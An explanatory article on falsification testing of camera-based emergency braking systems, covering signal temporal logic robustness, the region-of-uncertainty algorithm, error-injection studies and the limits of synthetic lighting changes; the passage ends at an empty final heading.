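# Falsification of camera-based perception systems under new object classes, lighting and distance

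## Falsification, safety specifications and camera-based braking

Falsification is the search for an input that makes a system violate a formal specification, a requirement precise enough for a program to check. A single such input, called a counterexample, shows that the system does not meet the requirement. Engineers first used falsification on simulated control systems such as automatic transmissions. Since 2017 researchers have also applied it to vehicles that depend on cameras and neural networks, where the input is a road scene. The search varies the next car's distance, its position on the road and the brightness of the image until the simulated vehicle violates its specification.

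The usual example is automatic emergency braking. *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) models such a system as a loop. A camera photographs the road, and a neural network detects whether the picture contains an obstacle. A controller uses the network's output, the car's speed and the distance ahead to set the brakes. Braking changes the car's position and therefore the next picture. The network's mistake on one picture may do no harm if it classifies later pictures correctly while the car still has room to stop.

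### What a detector outputs, and how it errs

An object detector turns a picture into a list of detections. Each detection has a class ("car", "pedestrian"), a rectangular box around the object, and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. Engineers choose a threshold and discard detections that score below it.

To grade a box, one compares it with the true box, which comes from a human annotator or from the simulator that drew the scene. The standard measure is intersection over union (IoU), the overlap of the two boxes divided by the area they cover together:

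$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{\text{area}(\text{predicted} \cap \text{true})}{\text{area}(\text{predicted} \cup \text{true})}$$

Suppose the true box is 100 pixels wide and 50 high, and the detector places a box of the same size 20 pixels too far to the right. The overlap is 80 × 50 = 4,000 pixels and the two boxes together cover 6,000, so the IoU is about 0.67. Benchmarks commonly accept a box of the right class if its IoU is at least 0.5.

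A false negative is a real object for which the detector gives no acceptable box. A false positive is a detection that matches no real object. A badly placed box can count as both, since it matches nothing and leaves the real object without an acceptable box. The 2017 experiments used a simpler model, a classifier that labels the whole picture "car" or "no car", so they did not involve boxes or IoU.

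False negatives and false positives have different consequences for a braking system. Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues (2019) used *VERIFAI*, a toolkit for this kind of testing, to simulate a car that had to steer around a broken-down vehicle and some traffic cones. When the broken-down vehicle was orange, the network failed to detect the cones in front of it. This false negative made the car change lanes too late, and it crashed. Truckers quoted in Land Line's *NHTSA*, a trade-press report of November 2026, complained of false positives in which the shadow of an overpass or guardrails on a curve set off emergency braking. The same report mentions 18 complaints that certain Freightliner trucks braked with no obstacle in the road, some of them to a full stop in a travel lane. Those are failures of whole braking systems, and a camera may or may not have been at fault. Lowering the confidence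 threshold generally reduces misses but increases false alarms, so no setting eliminates both.

### Why the specification describes the vehicle

The direct approach would be to specify what the network must do, then search for an image on which it does something else. Two obstacles to this approach have shaped most of the work since.

One is the number of pictures. A colour image of 1000 × 600 pixels consists of 1.8 million numbers, each with 256 possible values, so there are

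$$256^{1000 \times 600 \times 3}$$

such images, a figure with more than four million digits. Nearly all of them are noise. Dreossi and colleagues got round this by searching a few meaningful scene variables in place of pixels, with a program called a scene generator to turn each choice of variables into a picture.

The other obstacle is that nobody can write a formal definition of "looks like a car", and this is harder to overcome because more computing power does not help. *CAMUS* (2019), a proposal for building specifications out of simulators, points out that to state formally that a system detected every pedestrian, one must first know whether the image contains pedestrians, and where. The pixels alone do not formally provide this information. A procedure that extracted it from them without error would already be the perfect detector that researchers are trying to build.

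In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) thought a formal specification of the learned component might be unnecessary, and proposed specifying the end-to-end behaviour of the system that contains it. For example, "the car keeps a minimum distance from every object while it moves" is easy to formalise because it is defined in terms of positions and times, which a simulator tracks exactly, without reference to the neural network.

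Regulators write requirements of the same kind. According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, the US braking standard requires cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph and to handle pedestrians in daylight and in darkness. On 24 November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration proposed moving the main deadline from 2029 to 2031. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that the agency cited tests in which current systems had trouble at high speed and in low light.

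A violation of a system-level specification does not show what caused it. A car that starts a few metres behind a parked vehicle at 40 mph will hit it however good its perception is. So researchers still need to consider the network's own errors. Seshia and colleagues allow for this and suggest that a "likely" specification of the component could be enough to test it. In practice the scene generator supplies one, because whoever pasted a car into the picture knows that the correct label is "car".

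A component-level counterexample is an image that the detector gets wrong, while a system-level counterexample is a scene in which the whole vehicle violates its safety requirement. *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning* (Dreossi, Jha and Seshia, 2018) shows two road images that Inception-v3 misclassified, which an error count would treat alike. In one, the other car was too far away to be a hazard. In the second, it was slightly on the wrong side of the road and close enough that missing it could break the safe-distance requirement.

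### Signal temporal logic and the robustness value

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time. Its basic statements are inequalities about a signal, such as "the distance is at least 5 metres". One combines them with "and" and "not", and with operators that refer to a window of time: "always" (written G, for globally), "eventually" (F) and "until" (U). The braking requirement becomes

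$$\varphi = G_{[0,T]}\,(\mathrm{dist}(t) \geq 5)$$

which reads: at every moment from 0 to T, the distance to the obstacle is at least 5 metres. The 5 is an engineering choice. The Berkeley papers use 5 metres in one place and 2 in another, and in one experiment they ask only that the distance stay above zero, i.e. that there be no collision.

An ordinary logic would return true or false for each simulation run. STL can also return a number, the robustness value, which measures by how much the run satisfies the requirement (positive) or violates it (negative). (It has nothing to do with a network's robustness to small changes in its input, an unfortunate clash of terms.) The rules are short. The value of an inequality is its margin, here dist(t) − 5. "Not" flips the sign, and "and" takes the smaller of two values. "Always" takes the smallest value over the window, while "eventually" takes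 the largest. For the braking requirement this gives

$$\rho = \min_{t \in [0,T]} (\mathrm{dist}(t) - 5)$$

In a short run, the simulator might record distances of 12, 7, 3 and 6 metres, giving margins of 7, 2, −2 and 1. The robustness value is the smallest margin, −2, which means the car broke the requirement and was 2 metres too close at the worst moment. The later recovery to 6 metres doesn't change this value. The rule uses the minimum because the average margin, +2 in this run, would hide the violation. The simulator's time step also matters, because the recorded distances would miss a dip between two recorded moments.

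### Bug-finding as minimisation

An example from *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) shows why a numerical robustness value is more useful than a true-or-false verdict. A simulated car with an automatic transmission must keep its speed at or below 120 for the first 20 seconds. Full throttle early on and none afterwards gives a peak speed of 119.6 in that window and a robustness value of +0.42. Full throttle throughout gives 120.2 and −0.21, a counterexample. True-or-false verdicts would not distinguish the near miss from a run in which the car never moved. The robustness values for those two runs are 0.42 and 120, and a search program can use that difference to decide where to look next.

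Falsification therefore becomes a minimisation problem:

$$\min_{s_0,\,u}\ \rho(\varphi, M(s_0, u))$$

Here M is the simulator, s₀ the starting state and u the inputs over time. Each evaluation requires one simulation, and the search can stop as soon as it reaches a negative value. The minima and maxima inside the formula make the function jagged, with many local dips, and the simulator is often a black box, so the search usually uses optimisers that need no derivatives.

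The robustness function can become even less smooth when the loop includes a neural network. In one experiment by Dreossi and colleagues, the car starts 45 metres behind a stationary vehicle at 27 mph. The requirement is that the distance stay above zero, so the robustness value is the smallest distance in the run. In a dim picture with the other vehicle in the middle of the road, the classifier missed it and the value was −23.86. When they moved the vehicle to the right and changed nothing else, the value was +9.09, meaning the car never came closer than about 9 metres. The negative value seems to mean that the simulated car continued for almost 24 metres past the point of impact, and I would not read it as a measure of how bad the crash was. Because the braking changes when the label flips from "no car" to "car", an optimiser that relies on a gradual slope towards failure may not find one.

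### Falsification, verification and test sets

Verification, in the strict sense, is a proof that no violation exists. Seshia and colleagues describe its inputs as a model of the system, a model of the environment and a property. The output is yes or no, and a no typically comes with a counterexample. (They also use "formal verification" more loosely, for heuristic searches that start from a formal specification.) A proof gives more assurance than any number of clean test runs, but it is often unattainable. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues note that the verification problem is undecidable for many practical systems, which means that no algorithm can answer it in every case. A car model may also contain third-party code that nobody has specified. Dreossi and colleagues say that one cannot expect to prove such systems correct. Falsification looks for a single violation and needs only the ability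 to run the simulator, but failing to find one does not prove that none exists.

Testing on a fixed dataset is different again. One collects labelled pictures, runs the network on them and reports the share it gets wrong:

$$\text{error rate} = \frac{\text{false positives} + \text{false negatives}}{\text{number of pictures}}$$

Accuracy on a test collection is an average over the images it contains, and measuring it does not involve a vehicle. In the second experiment in the 2017 paper, the researchers trained a network to recognise cows on the road in a driving simulator. They used about 1,000 images, held back a fifth of them for validation, and reached an accuracy of 0.95, or roughly ten mistakes in 200 images. Then they varied the cow's sideways position, its rotation and the strength of the red colour channel. They found a cluster of misclassified scenes, and most of the simulations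 they ran with misclassified images ended with the car hitting the cow. The accuracy of 0.95 summarised the validation set fairly, but it did not show that some of the errors were concentrated in one region of ordinary-looking scenes, where a car may get the wrong answer repeatedly.

Falsification can test only the requirements that someone has written into the specification. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, notes that the method needs manually designed requirements and therefore serves mainly to test whole systems.

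### Altered pixels and ordinary scenes

Readers who have met failures of image recognition before have probably met adversarial examples: pictures with a small, often invisible change that makes a network give the wrong label. An attacker looks for the smallest perturbation δ for which the label of x + δ differs from the label of x. A well-known shortcut, the fast gradient sign method, computes

$$\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x))$$

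where L is the network's loss, the error measure used in training. Every pixel value moves by the same tiny amount ε, in whichever direction increases the error. The result is a precise pattern across the whole image, and weather or traffic would hardly produce it by chance.

Dreossi and colleagues argue for prioritizing semantic modifications, such as parking a car further to the left or showing the same road at dusk. Dusk can change almost every pixel in an image by far more than an adversarial perturbation would, without any attacker. They consider pixel attacks worth studying for security, but they object that most work on adversarial examples ignored both what can plausibly happen on a road and whether the resulting error would matter to the vehicle.

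### From control systems to cameras

The search method is older than its use on cameras. *Time Robustness in MTL and Expressivity in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (2015) traces falsification by optimisation to the introduction of robustness values for an earlier temporal logic related to STL. Breach (2010) and S-TaLiRo (2011) made the approach practical for control engineers. Both tools simplify the search by describing an input signal with a finite set of numbers. In the transmission example, seven throttle settings and three brake settings define a 50-second drive, so the optimiser works in ten dimensions.

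In 2017 Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia extended temporal-logic falsification to systems with learned perception, to their knowledge the first to do so. They kept Breach for the vehicle, whose only inputs were a starting speed and a starting distance. A camera picture has 1.8 million input values, so they gave the pictures to a separate analyser that searches position, distance and brightness. The two are linked by the region of uncertainty, the set of conditions that are safe if perception is always right and unsafe if it is always wrong. The analyser looks for misclassified pictures inside that region, and Breach then checks whether the misclassifications make the car crash.

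## Finding where a perception error can cause a crash

A braking system can misread many pictures without any effect on the car. The other vehicle may be too far away to matter, radar may already have measured its distance, or the car may be too close to stop in time. Dreossi and colleagues therefore analyze the vehicle first, without the network. They work out the starting speeds and distances at which the network's output determines whether the car stops or crashes, and then look for pictures that the network gets wrong.

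### The algorithm

The validity domain of a requirement is the set of inputs for which it holds. The algorithm computes it twice, with two imaginary detectors.

1. In the simulator, replace the network with a perfect detector, which gives the right answer for every picture.
2. Compute the validity domain of this simplified system, U⁺. Inputs outside it violate the requirement even though perception is flawless.
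3. Replace the network with a detector that gives the wrong answer for every picture.
4. Compute the validity domain again, U⁻.
5. Subtract U⁻ from U⁺ to get the region of uncertainty:

$$U_{\mathrm{rou}} = U^{+} \setminus U^{-}$$

6. Search the pictures that belong to this region for ones that the real network misclassifies.
7. Put the real network back, run the full system on those pictures and keep the runs that violate the requirement.
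8. Return these runs together with the inputs that failed in step 2.

An abstraction is a simplified stand-in for a component. The perfect detector is called an optimistic abstraction, and the always-wrong one a pessimistic abstraction. Neither needs pictures, because the simulator's own data show whether there is a vehicle ahead, and it can send the controller the right answer or its opposite. Steps 1 to 5 therefore search over a speed and a distance, and pictures aren't used until step 6.

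Steps 3 to 5 are optional. Without them, the region is all of U⁺, so the search for misclassified pictures must cover a larger space. If step 7 shows that the errors are harmless, the algorithm updates the region and returns to step 6. It repeats this until it finds a counterexample or runs out of computing time. Tools such as Breach approximate a validity domain by simulating a finite sample of starting conditions, so the region's boundaries are also estimates.

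### A car with a 30-metre radar

For their first case study, the researchers modelled a car with a four-speed automatic transmission in Simulink, a program for simulating control systems. A radar measures the distance to obstacles up to 30 metres away. Beyond that, the car depends on a camera and an image classifier.

The braking controller computes the time to collision and switches between four modes. In safe mode the car does not need to brake, and in warning mode the driver should brake. If the driver does nothing, braking mode slows the car automatically. When a crash is unavoidable, collision mitigation mode applies the brakes fully to limit the damage. If the classifier detects an obstacle beyond radar range, the controller switches to warning mode.

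The car started 0 to 60 metres behind a stationary vehicle, at a speed of 0 to 40 mph, and had to keep the distance above zero. Because the controller uses the classifier only beyond 30 metres, the researchers could limit their search to starting distances of 30 metres or more. There is always a vehicle ahead, so a classifier that is always wrong outputs "no car" every time, and the pessimistic system behaves like a car without a camera.

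One candidate was a start at 25 mph and 40 metres. The 40 metres fix how far away the other vehicle must appear in the picture, which leaves its sideways position and the brightness to choose. The researchers had already mapped the errors of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and the map showed that it missed cars near the middle of a dim road. They generated such a picture, ran the full simulation with it and got a robustness value of −24.60, i.e. a crash. They did the same for other starting conditions:

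| Starting speed | Starting distance | Robustness value | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 40 m | −24.60 | crash |
| 27 mph | 45 m | −23.86 | crash |
| 31 mph | 56 m | −24.38 | crash |
| 24 mph | 35 m | 7.40 | no crash |
| 25 mph | 45 m | 7.67 | no crash |
| 28 mph | 50 m | 9.93 | no crash |

Harmful and harmless errors can occur under similar conditions. At 45 metres, a 2 mph difference in speed separates a car that stays 7.67 metres clear from one that crashes. At 25 mph, starting 5 metres nearer also makes the difference between a safe run and a crash. Distance alone doesn't identify the harmful errors, because the harmless error at 35 metres involved a nearer obstacle than any of the three crashes, so the vehicle model has to be run to tell them apart.

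To check that the misclassifications had caused the crashes, the researchers moved the other vehicle sideways to where they expected AlexNet to recognise it. This removed the failure at 27 mph and 45 metres, the pair of runs described earlier, and at 31 mph and 56 metres, where the value rose from −24.38 to 12.41. They had not changed the car, its brakes or the distance, so the difference must have come from the classifier's output.

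By contrast, an isolated error by Inception-v3, a later network that did better on these road scenes, made no difference to whether there was a crash. The network got most of the pictures right but missed a car 4.88 metres away. That distance is well within radar range, where the controller does not use the classifier, so the simulated car crashed at the same starting speeds, from 4 to 40 mph, as it had with a perfect detector. The missed car on the wrong side of the road, which Dreossi and colleagues had presented as a potential hazard, was a similar Inception-v3 error. Whether such a miss is dangerous depends on the car's other sensors.

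The published numbers also allow an estimate of how much searching the region saves. The scene generator takes a depth setting between 0 and 1. The study's settings of 0.0244, 0.2, 0.225 and 0.28 correspond to 4.88, 40, 45 and 56 metres, which is 200 metres per unit, so the axis runs from 0 to about 200 metres. Only settings from 0.15 to 0.30 (30 to 60 metres) can matter here, and they make up 15% of the axis. The researchers used 1,000 sample pictures to compare the two networks. If that many were spread evenly along the axis, about 850 would show a vehicle either within radar range or beyond the study's longest starting distance. The true saving is larger, because only some starting speeds within the band belong to the region.

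The band would be different for another car. The upper limit of 60 metres is just the farthest distance the researchers considered. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so at 62 mph, the top speed for vehicle-to-vehicle tests in the US braking standard, a car needs about 2.4 times as much distance to brake as it does at 40 mph.

### Steady errors and flickering ones

The subtraction removes every condition in which the car is safe with both imaginary detectors. According to Dreossi and colleagues, the remaining region consists of all the environment behaviours that could lead to a system failure when the network malfunctions. They "expect" U⁺ to contain U⁻ but do not prove it.

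Even a proof of that would show only that a perfect detector is at least as safe as an always-wrong one. A real network is right about some images and wrong about others, and this mixture can be less safe than either extreme. This objection does not appear in the papers, but it follows from the definitions, and a small invented controller is enough to show it.

Suppose the controller receives ten pictures a second. It brakes if the camera detects an obstacle in three pictures in a row, or if the radar and camera readings conflict for five in a row. The car is travelling at 15 metres per second towards an obstacle 30 metres away and needs 20 metres to stop once the brakes are on.

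- With a perfect detector, the brakes come on after 0.3 seconds and the car stops with 5.5 metres to spare.
- With an always-wrong detector, the radar rule applies the brakes after 0.5 seconds and the car stops with 2.5 metres to spare.
- With a detector that is right about every other picture, neither count ever gets past one. The brakes stay off and the car hits the obstacle after two seconds.

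A detector that is right half the time causes a crash from this starting condition, even though the condition lies outside the region of uncertainty. The crash results from the controller's memory of earlier pictures, although each braking rule is reasonable by itself.

Real controllers have such memory. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl, 2025) simulated cars that use LiDAR, a laser scanner, and corrupted the list of objects that reached the controller. When the vehicle ahead vanished from the list for more than 0.4 seconds in highway driving and then returned, the controller treated it as a new object and restarted its hazard estimate, which delayed braking by 0.6 seconds on average. The car crashed in 27.3% of runs, whereas it never crashed in this scenario without injected errors. When detections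 alternated from frame to frame, the braking oscillated in 52.4% of runs.

Ganiuly and colleagues also tried out a safeguard much like the camera rule in the invented controller: no emergency braking until an obstacle has been present for three consecutive frames. It reduced false emergency braking by 63.7%. A rule of this kind is thus a realistic design choice, and it makes the car depend on an unbroken run of detections. Their experiments do not show that flicker is worse than blindness, however, because the vehicles they removed always came back. (The software of the test car in the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, had a related weakness, in that it kept changing its label for the pedestrian.)

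The authors' expectation may well hold in the Simulink study, because the classifier supplies warnings and a car that gets some warnings is probably no worse off than one that gets none. The expectation would need a separate argument for a controller with counters, timers or object tracks. Simulating the two extreme detectors does not prove that conditions outside the region are safe.

### What a sound region requires

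A sound version has to allow the detector any output at every step. One then subtracts a different set:

$$U^{\mathrm{any}} = \{\,u \in U : \varphi \text{ holds for every output sequence } y_1, \dots, y_n\,\}$$

If a starting condition belongs to U^any, the car is safe whatever the network outputs. The difference U⁺ \ U^any therefore contains every condition in which perfect perception avoids a violation but some sequence of errors causes one. Being always right and being always wrong are only two of the possible sequences. With a yes-or-no classifier and ten images a second, ten seconds of driving allow 2¹⁰⁰ sequences, or about 10³⁰, which is too many to simulate one at a time. Instead, one can work backwards by marking the crash states, then marking every state from which some output leads to a marked state, and repeating the second step until it adds no new states.

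Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, did this for an aircraft that uses a camera to steer along a taxiway. They too start with perfect perception, to find and fix faults in the controller. Then they work backwards through a finite model of the controller and the aircraft to derive the "weakest assumption", which describes all the sequences of network outputs that keep the system safe. Within the model, a network guarantees safety exactly when it satisfies this assumption.

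That is a much stronger result than the Berkeley algorithm can give, but it has two drawbacks. It requires an explicit model of the controller and the vehicle, whereas falsification needs only a black-box simulator. Păsăreanu and colleagues also consider it infeasible to prove that an actual network, fed by an actual camera, satisfies the assumption. They propose to monitor the network's outputs while the aircraft is moving and compare them with the assumption.

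Allowing any output also avoids having to choose what a simulated "always wrong" system should output. A yes-or-no classifier can be wrong in only one way, but an object detector can miss the car, place it too far away, give it the wrong class or add a second car beside it.

However, a sound region can be very large, and a real detector will never produce most of the sequences it covers. A search guided by the region may therefore spend time on conditions that would be dangerous only with an unrealistic detector. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) instead replaces the camera and network with a table of probabilities estimated from recorded data. The table gives the probability of each output for each true state of the system. The vehicle and its perception then form a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state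 depends only on the current state. Analyzing this chain gives the probability of reaching an error state.

The method uses a separate table for each environment condition, which matters when misses are concentrated in particular conditions. Suppose a detector misses one picture in ten overall. If the misses are independent, the probability of ten in a row is one in ten billion. If instead the detector is reliable in nine scenes out of ten and misses every picture in the tenth, the probability is one in ten. A single table made from all the data would give the same miss rate in both cases and would badly underestimate the danger in the second.

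### Injecting errors into the driving software

One can also corrupt the information that reaches the controller without ever running the network. Ganiuly and colleagues used this method, called error injection. It shows which errors a given controller can tolerate, but not whether a real camera would ever produce the injected errors.

Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, ran 18,356 simulations of a car crossing an intersection without traffic lights. Five vehicles with right of way came from the left, and the car had to find a gap. In 9,661 of the runs the researchers switched on one of six types of error. Roughly one baseline run in a hundred ended in a collision, and the errors changed the odds as follows:

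| Injected error | Odds of collision relative to baseline |
|---|---|
| Missed vehicle | 5.20 |
| Blind region in the field of view | 4.92 |
| Rotation of the perceived scene | 2.52 |
| Phantom vehicle | 2.23 |
| Delay | 1.81 |
| Wrong distance to the intersection | 1.46 (not statistically significant) |

Within each type of error, the effect depended heavily on the details. Errors about the first crossing vehicle, whether a miss or a phantom, multiplied the odds by 6.09, while the same errors about the third vehicle multiplied them by 0.24. A rotation of 25 degrees to the right multiplied the odds by 7.23, but no rotation to the left had a statistically significant effect. A delay of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds, but one of 0.29 seconds made no significant difference. Most of this probably reflects the layout of one intersection with traffic from one side, as the researchers say of several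 results. Still, the results support the idea behind the region of uncertainty, that one cannot judge an error apart from the situation it occurs in.

The figure of 0.24 raises the possibility that a wrong output is sometimes safer than a right one. For example, an error about the third vehicle might lead the car to choose a different gap. The evidence is weak because the published odds imply only about three collisions in a thousand runs, compared with about a dozen at the baseline rate. Still, the possibility affects the last step of the Berkeley algorithm, which returns every condition that fails with perfect perception as a counterexample, without running the real network on it. If a false alarm slows the car early, the real system may pass under a condition where the system with perfect perception fails. Rerunning those conditions with the real network would show whether this happens.

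For this controller, permanent errors are evidently worse on average than flickering ones, the opposite of the invented controller. Permanent errors multiplied the odds of a collision by 3.86 and intermittent ones by 2.34. The true gap is probably wider, because many of the "permanent" runs contained no injected error. A single random draw at the start of each of these runs decided whether it would contain the error, with a probability between 1% and 50%. The average over the five settings is about 18%, so roughly four in five runs had no error. A sound region also has to cover the exceptions where flicker is worse, which an average does not reveal.

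The same arithmetic casts doubt on the study's other measure, the smallest distance between the car and the crossing traffic. It averaged 8.62 metres in the baseline runs and 1.73 metres less in the runs testing permanent errors. But if only 18% of those runs contained an error, errors could lower the average by only about 1.57 metres, even if the distance fell to zero in every run that had one. Something else probably differed between the two sets of runs. The collision odds look more trustworthy because they rise with the probability of an error, from 0.64 times the baseline at 1% to 8.53 times at 50%.

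Nascimento and colleagues used a deliberately simple controller, but Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a commercial planner for self-driving trucks. They simulated a vehicle cutting in ahead of the truck and, at every time step, added noise that grew with distance to the position the planner received for that vehicle. Along the road, the noise had a standard deviation of 1 metre plus 2% of the distance, or 2 metres for a vehicle 50 metres away. Random noise of this kind caused no collisions in 2,000 runs, while a simple textbook driver model crashed in 40.1% of runs in the same kind of test.

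The researchers then searched for noise sequences that would make the truck crash. Adaptive stress testing, in which a program learns by trial and error which noise to add, produced collisions in 94.6% of 300 runs. A generative model trained on the most dangerous sequences produced nine collisions in another 300. These figures measure how often each search succeeded, not how often the truck would crash on a road. Stress testing also used much less probable noise than the generative model did, so its crashes are easier to find but less likely to happen.

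In four of the nine collisions, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the crash. Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner, because braking within the truck's limits could still have prevented them. When they analysed 300 of the stress-testing crashes, they found that the noise just before the collision mattered most, and that errors along the road mattered more than errors to the side. A test with an always-right and an always-wrong detector cannot reveal this because it never varies the error over time.

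A test of the whole vehicle may not reveal a camera error if the vehicle also has other sensors. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes FADE, a program that searches for harmful camera and LiDAR faults in Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. In its comparison with an existing benchmark, darkness and changes in lens brightness averaged 0.4 and 0.5 safety violations, while two LiDAR faults averaged 41.1 and 51. Apollo combines the two sensors but seems to have depended mainly on the LiDAR in these tests, so a car with only cameras could react very differently to the same darkness.

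## Turning distance and lighting into variables that can be searched

The region of uncertainty consists of speeds and distances, but the network takes pictures as input. In the Simulink study, Dreossi and colleagues connected the two through three scene variables: the other car's sideways position, its distance and the picture's brightness. Each variable runs from 0 to 1, so every scene is a point in a cube with sides of length 1. Such a set of searchable scene variables is called a semantic feature space.

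### From a point to a picture

Two functions connect the cube A with a set of pictures X̃:

$$\gamma: A \to \tilde{X} \qquad\qquad \alpha: \tilde{X} \to A$$

The concretisation function γ is the scene generator. It turns the point (0, 0, 0) into a dim picture with the car on the left, close to the camera. Raising the first number to 1 moves the car to the right, and (1, 1, 1) gives a bright picture with the car on the right and far away. The abstraction function α recovers the three numbers from a picture.

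X̃ contains only pictures that the generator can draw, which in this case meant one car on a two-lane desert highway. Most ordinary photographs have no coordinates in the cube because no setting would reproduce them. A search of the cube therefore covers this car and road thoroughly but doesn't cover any other scene. The advantage of using generated pictures is that each one comes with a label, including the car's exact position.

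### Drawing a car farther away

The early generators cut and pasted images. In *Systematic Testing of Convolutional Neural Networks for Autonomous Driving*, Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2017) placed a cut-out car on a photograph of a road. To move the car away from the camera, their program shrank it and shifted it towards the vanishing point, where the edges of the road appear to meet. This gives the right perspective on a flat road, where a car twice as far away looks half as tall and its wheels touch the road half as far below the horizon. Their third variable was contrast, not brightness.

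Equal steps in the picture are not equal steps in metres, however. If the distance setting t moves the car evenly from its nearest position, d₀ metres away, to the vanishing point, then the distance it appears to have is

$$d(t) = \frac{d_0}{1-t}$$

If the nearest position is 5 metres, a setting of 0.5 puts the car at 10 metres and a setting of 0.9 puts it at 50. Nine in ten evenly spaced settings would show a car less than 50 metres away, so a test that covers the cube evenly could contain few distant cars.

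The conversion matters even more once a vehicle simulator uses the result. In the Simulink study, the researchers set it by hand at 200 metres per unit. That scale can't be exact at the near end, where a setting of 0 would put the car 0 metres away, filling the frame. If the generator also spaced the cars evenly in the picture, a car meant to be 40 metres away would have looked much closer, and the simulator would have applied the network's error at the wrong distance.

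A year later, *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) expanded the search space to 14 dimensions. Each scene combined one of 35 road backgrounds with up to three cars, chosen from 36 models. Four of the dimensions select the background and the model of each car. The other ten set each car's sideways position and distance, and the brightness, sharpness, contrast and colour of the picture. With three cars, there are about 1.6 million combinations of background and models, even without varying the cars' positions or the picture settings.

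For each road, a person drew a trapezoid where cars could stand and specified how large a car should look at its near and far edges. The program worked out the sizes in between and checked that every car was visible. Dreossi and colleagues defined the distance between two scenes as one point for each background or car model that differs, plus the straight-line distance for the other ten variables. Under this rule, replacing a forest with a car park counts as much as sliding one car across the full width of the road. The rule is convenient for keeping a set of pictures varied, but it doesn't measure how different two scenes are to a network.

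### The first blind-spot maps

A generator can be used to map a network's errors. For the cube, Dreossi and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures, recorded whether the network recognised the car in each, and interpolated between the results. They did this for AlexNet and Inception-v3, and Inception-v3 made fewer mistakes. AlexNet usually recognised cars in either lane, so its misses in the middle of the road may come from a lack of pictures of cars there in its training. The braking study used these misses to cause crashes.

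The maps are approximations. On 300 new random pictures, AlexNet's map disagreed with AlexNet on 26, and Inception-v3's map disagreed with Inception-v3 on 52. Inception-v3 was the better network, but its map was less accurate, probably because scattered errors are harder to interpolate than one large cluster. A coloured region on such a map is a good place to look for a failure, but one still has to run the network there to confirm it.

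The other generator produced maps for two object detectors, SqueezeDet and YOLO, from 1,000 pictures of a Honda Civic on a country road. SqueezeDet's confidence and IoU were generally high, except in a blind spot towards the right of the road. YOLO's confidence and IoU both fell as the car moved away, and it had a blind area on the far left. Dreossi and colleagues limit these findings to this car and this background. With only one background, the blind spot on the right could be due to the car's position or to what was behind it, and repeating the test on other roads would show which.

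All four networks are now old, so the maps are not a reliable guide to current detectors. The form of the result is still useful because it gives each failure a location on the road, which an engineer can check against the places where the vehicle depends on its camera.

### Why a darkened picture is not a night picture

The simplest way to darken a picture is to multiply every pixel value by the same factor, say 0.2. This preserves the ratios between pixels, so a car twice as bright as the road behind it stays twice as bright. A passing cloud has roughly this effect, but night changes the ratios because the light comes from different places.

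A car's headlights illuminate a cone ahead of it, and the light that reaches a surface falls with the square of the distance. An unlit obstacle at 80 metres receives a quarter of the light it would at 40. On a dark road, brightness therefore depends on distance, although the cube treats them as separate axes. A darkened daytime picture also shows cars with their lamps off and daylight shadows under them, and it lacks glare. Oncoming headlights or a low sun can overload part of the sensor and spread scattered light over whatever is next to them, whereas a multiplier only makes bright areas darker.

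The camera also behaves differently in the dark. A pixel that collects N photons on average fluctuates by about √N, so the noise is 1% with 10,000 photons and 10% with 100. Multiplying a daytime picture by 0.01 darkens it but leaves the noise at 1% instead of raising it to 10%. The camera also compensates for the dark by exposing for longer and amplifying the signal. The resulting picture can be nearly as bright as a daytime one, but grainy and smeared, since a car moving at 25 metres per second travels 83 centimetres during an exposure of a thirtieth of a second.

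Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, compared artificial and real conditions directly. They took many segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel, and scored them on artificially altered pictures and on ACDC, a collection of real road scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Then they calculated how closely the two sets of scores rise and fall together, where 1 is a perfect match:

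| Artificial change | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 changes | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

The brightness test accounts for about 7% of the variation between networks at night, a figure found by squaring the correlation. This is a slightly unfair test of dimming, because the standard "brightness" change makes pictures lighter. That caveat does not apply to the fog result. Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, and an effect laid over a flat picture cannot reproduce that without the distance to each pixel. Frost, which is a semi-transparent picture of ice, predicted real fog better than artificial fog did.

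*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) reports the same weak correlations for brightness and fog but interprets them the opposite way, treating any positive correlation as a further argument for artificial tests over collecting real pictures. The average correlation of 0.759 does support using artificial changes to rank networks. But falsification presents a particular picture as a failure, which requires more than a ranking, and a correlation of 0.27 gives little reason to trust a particular dark picture.

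### What real darkness and fog do to detectors

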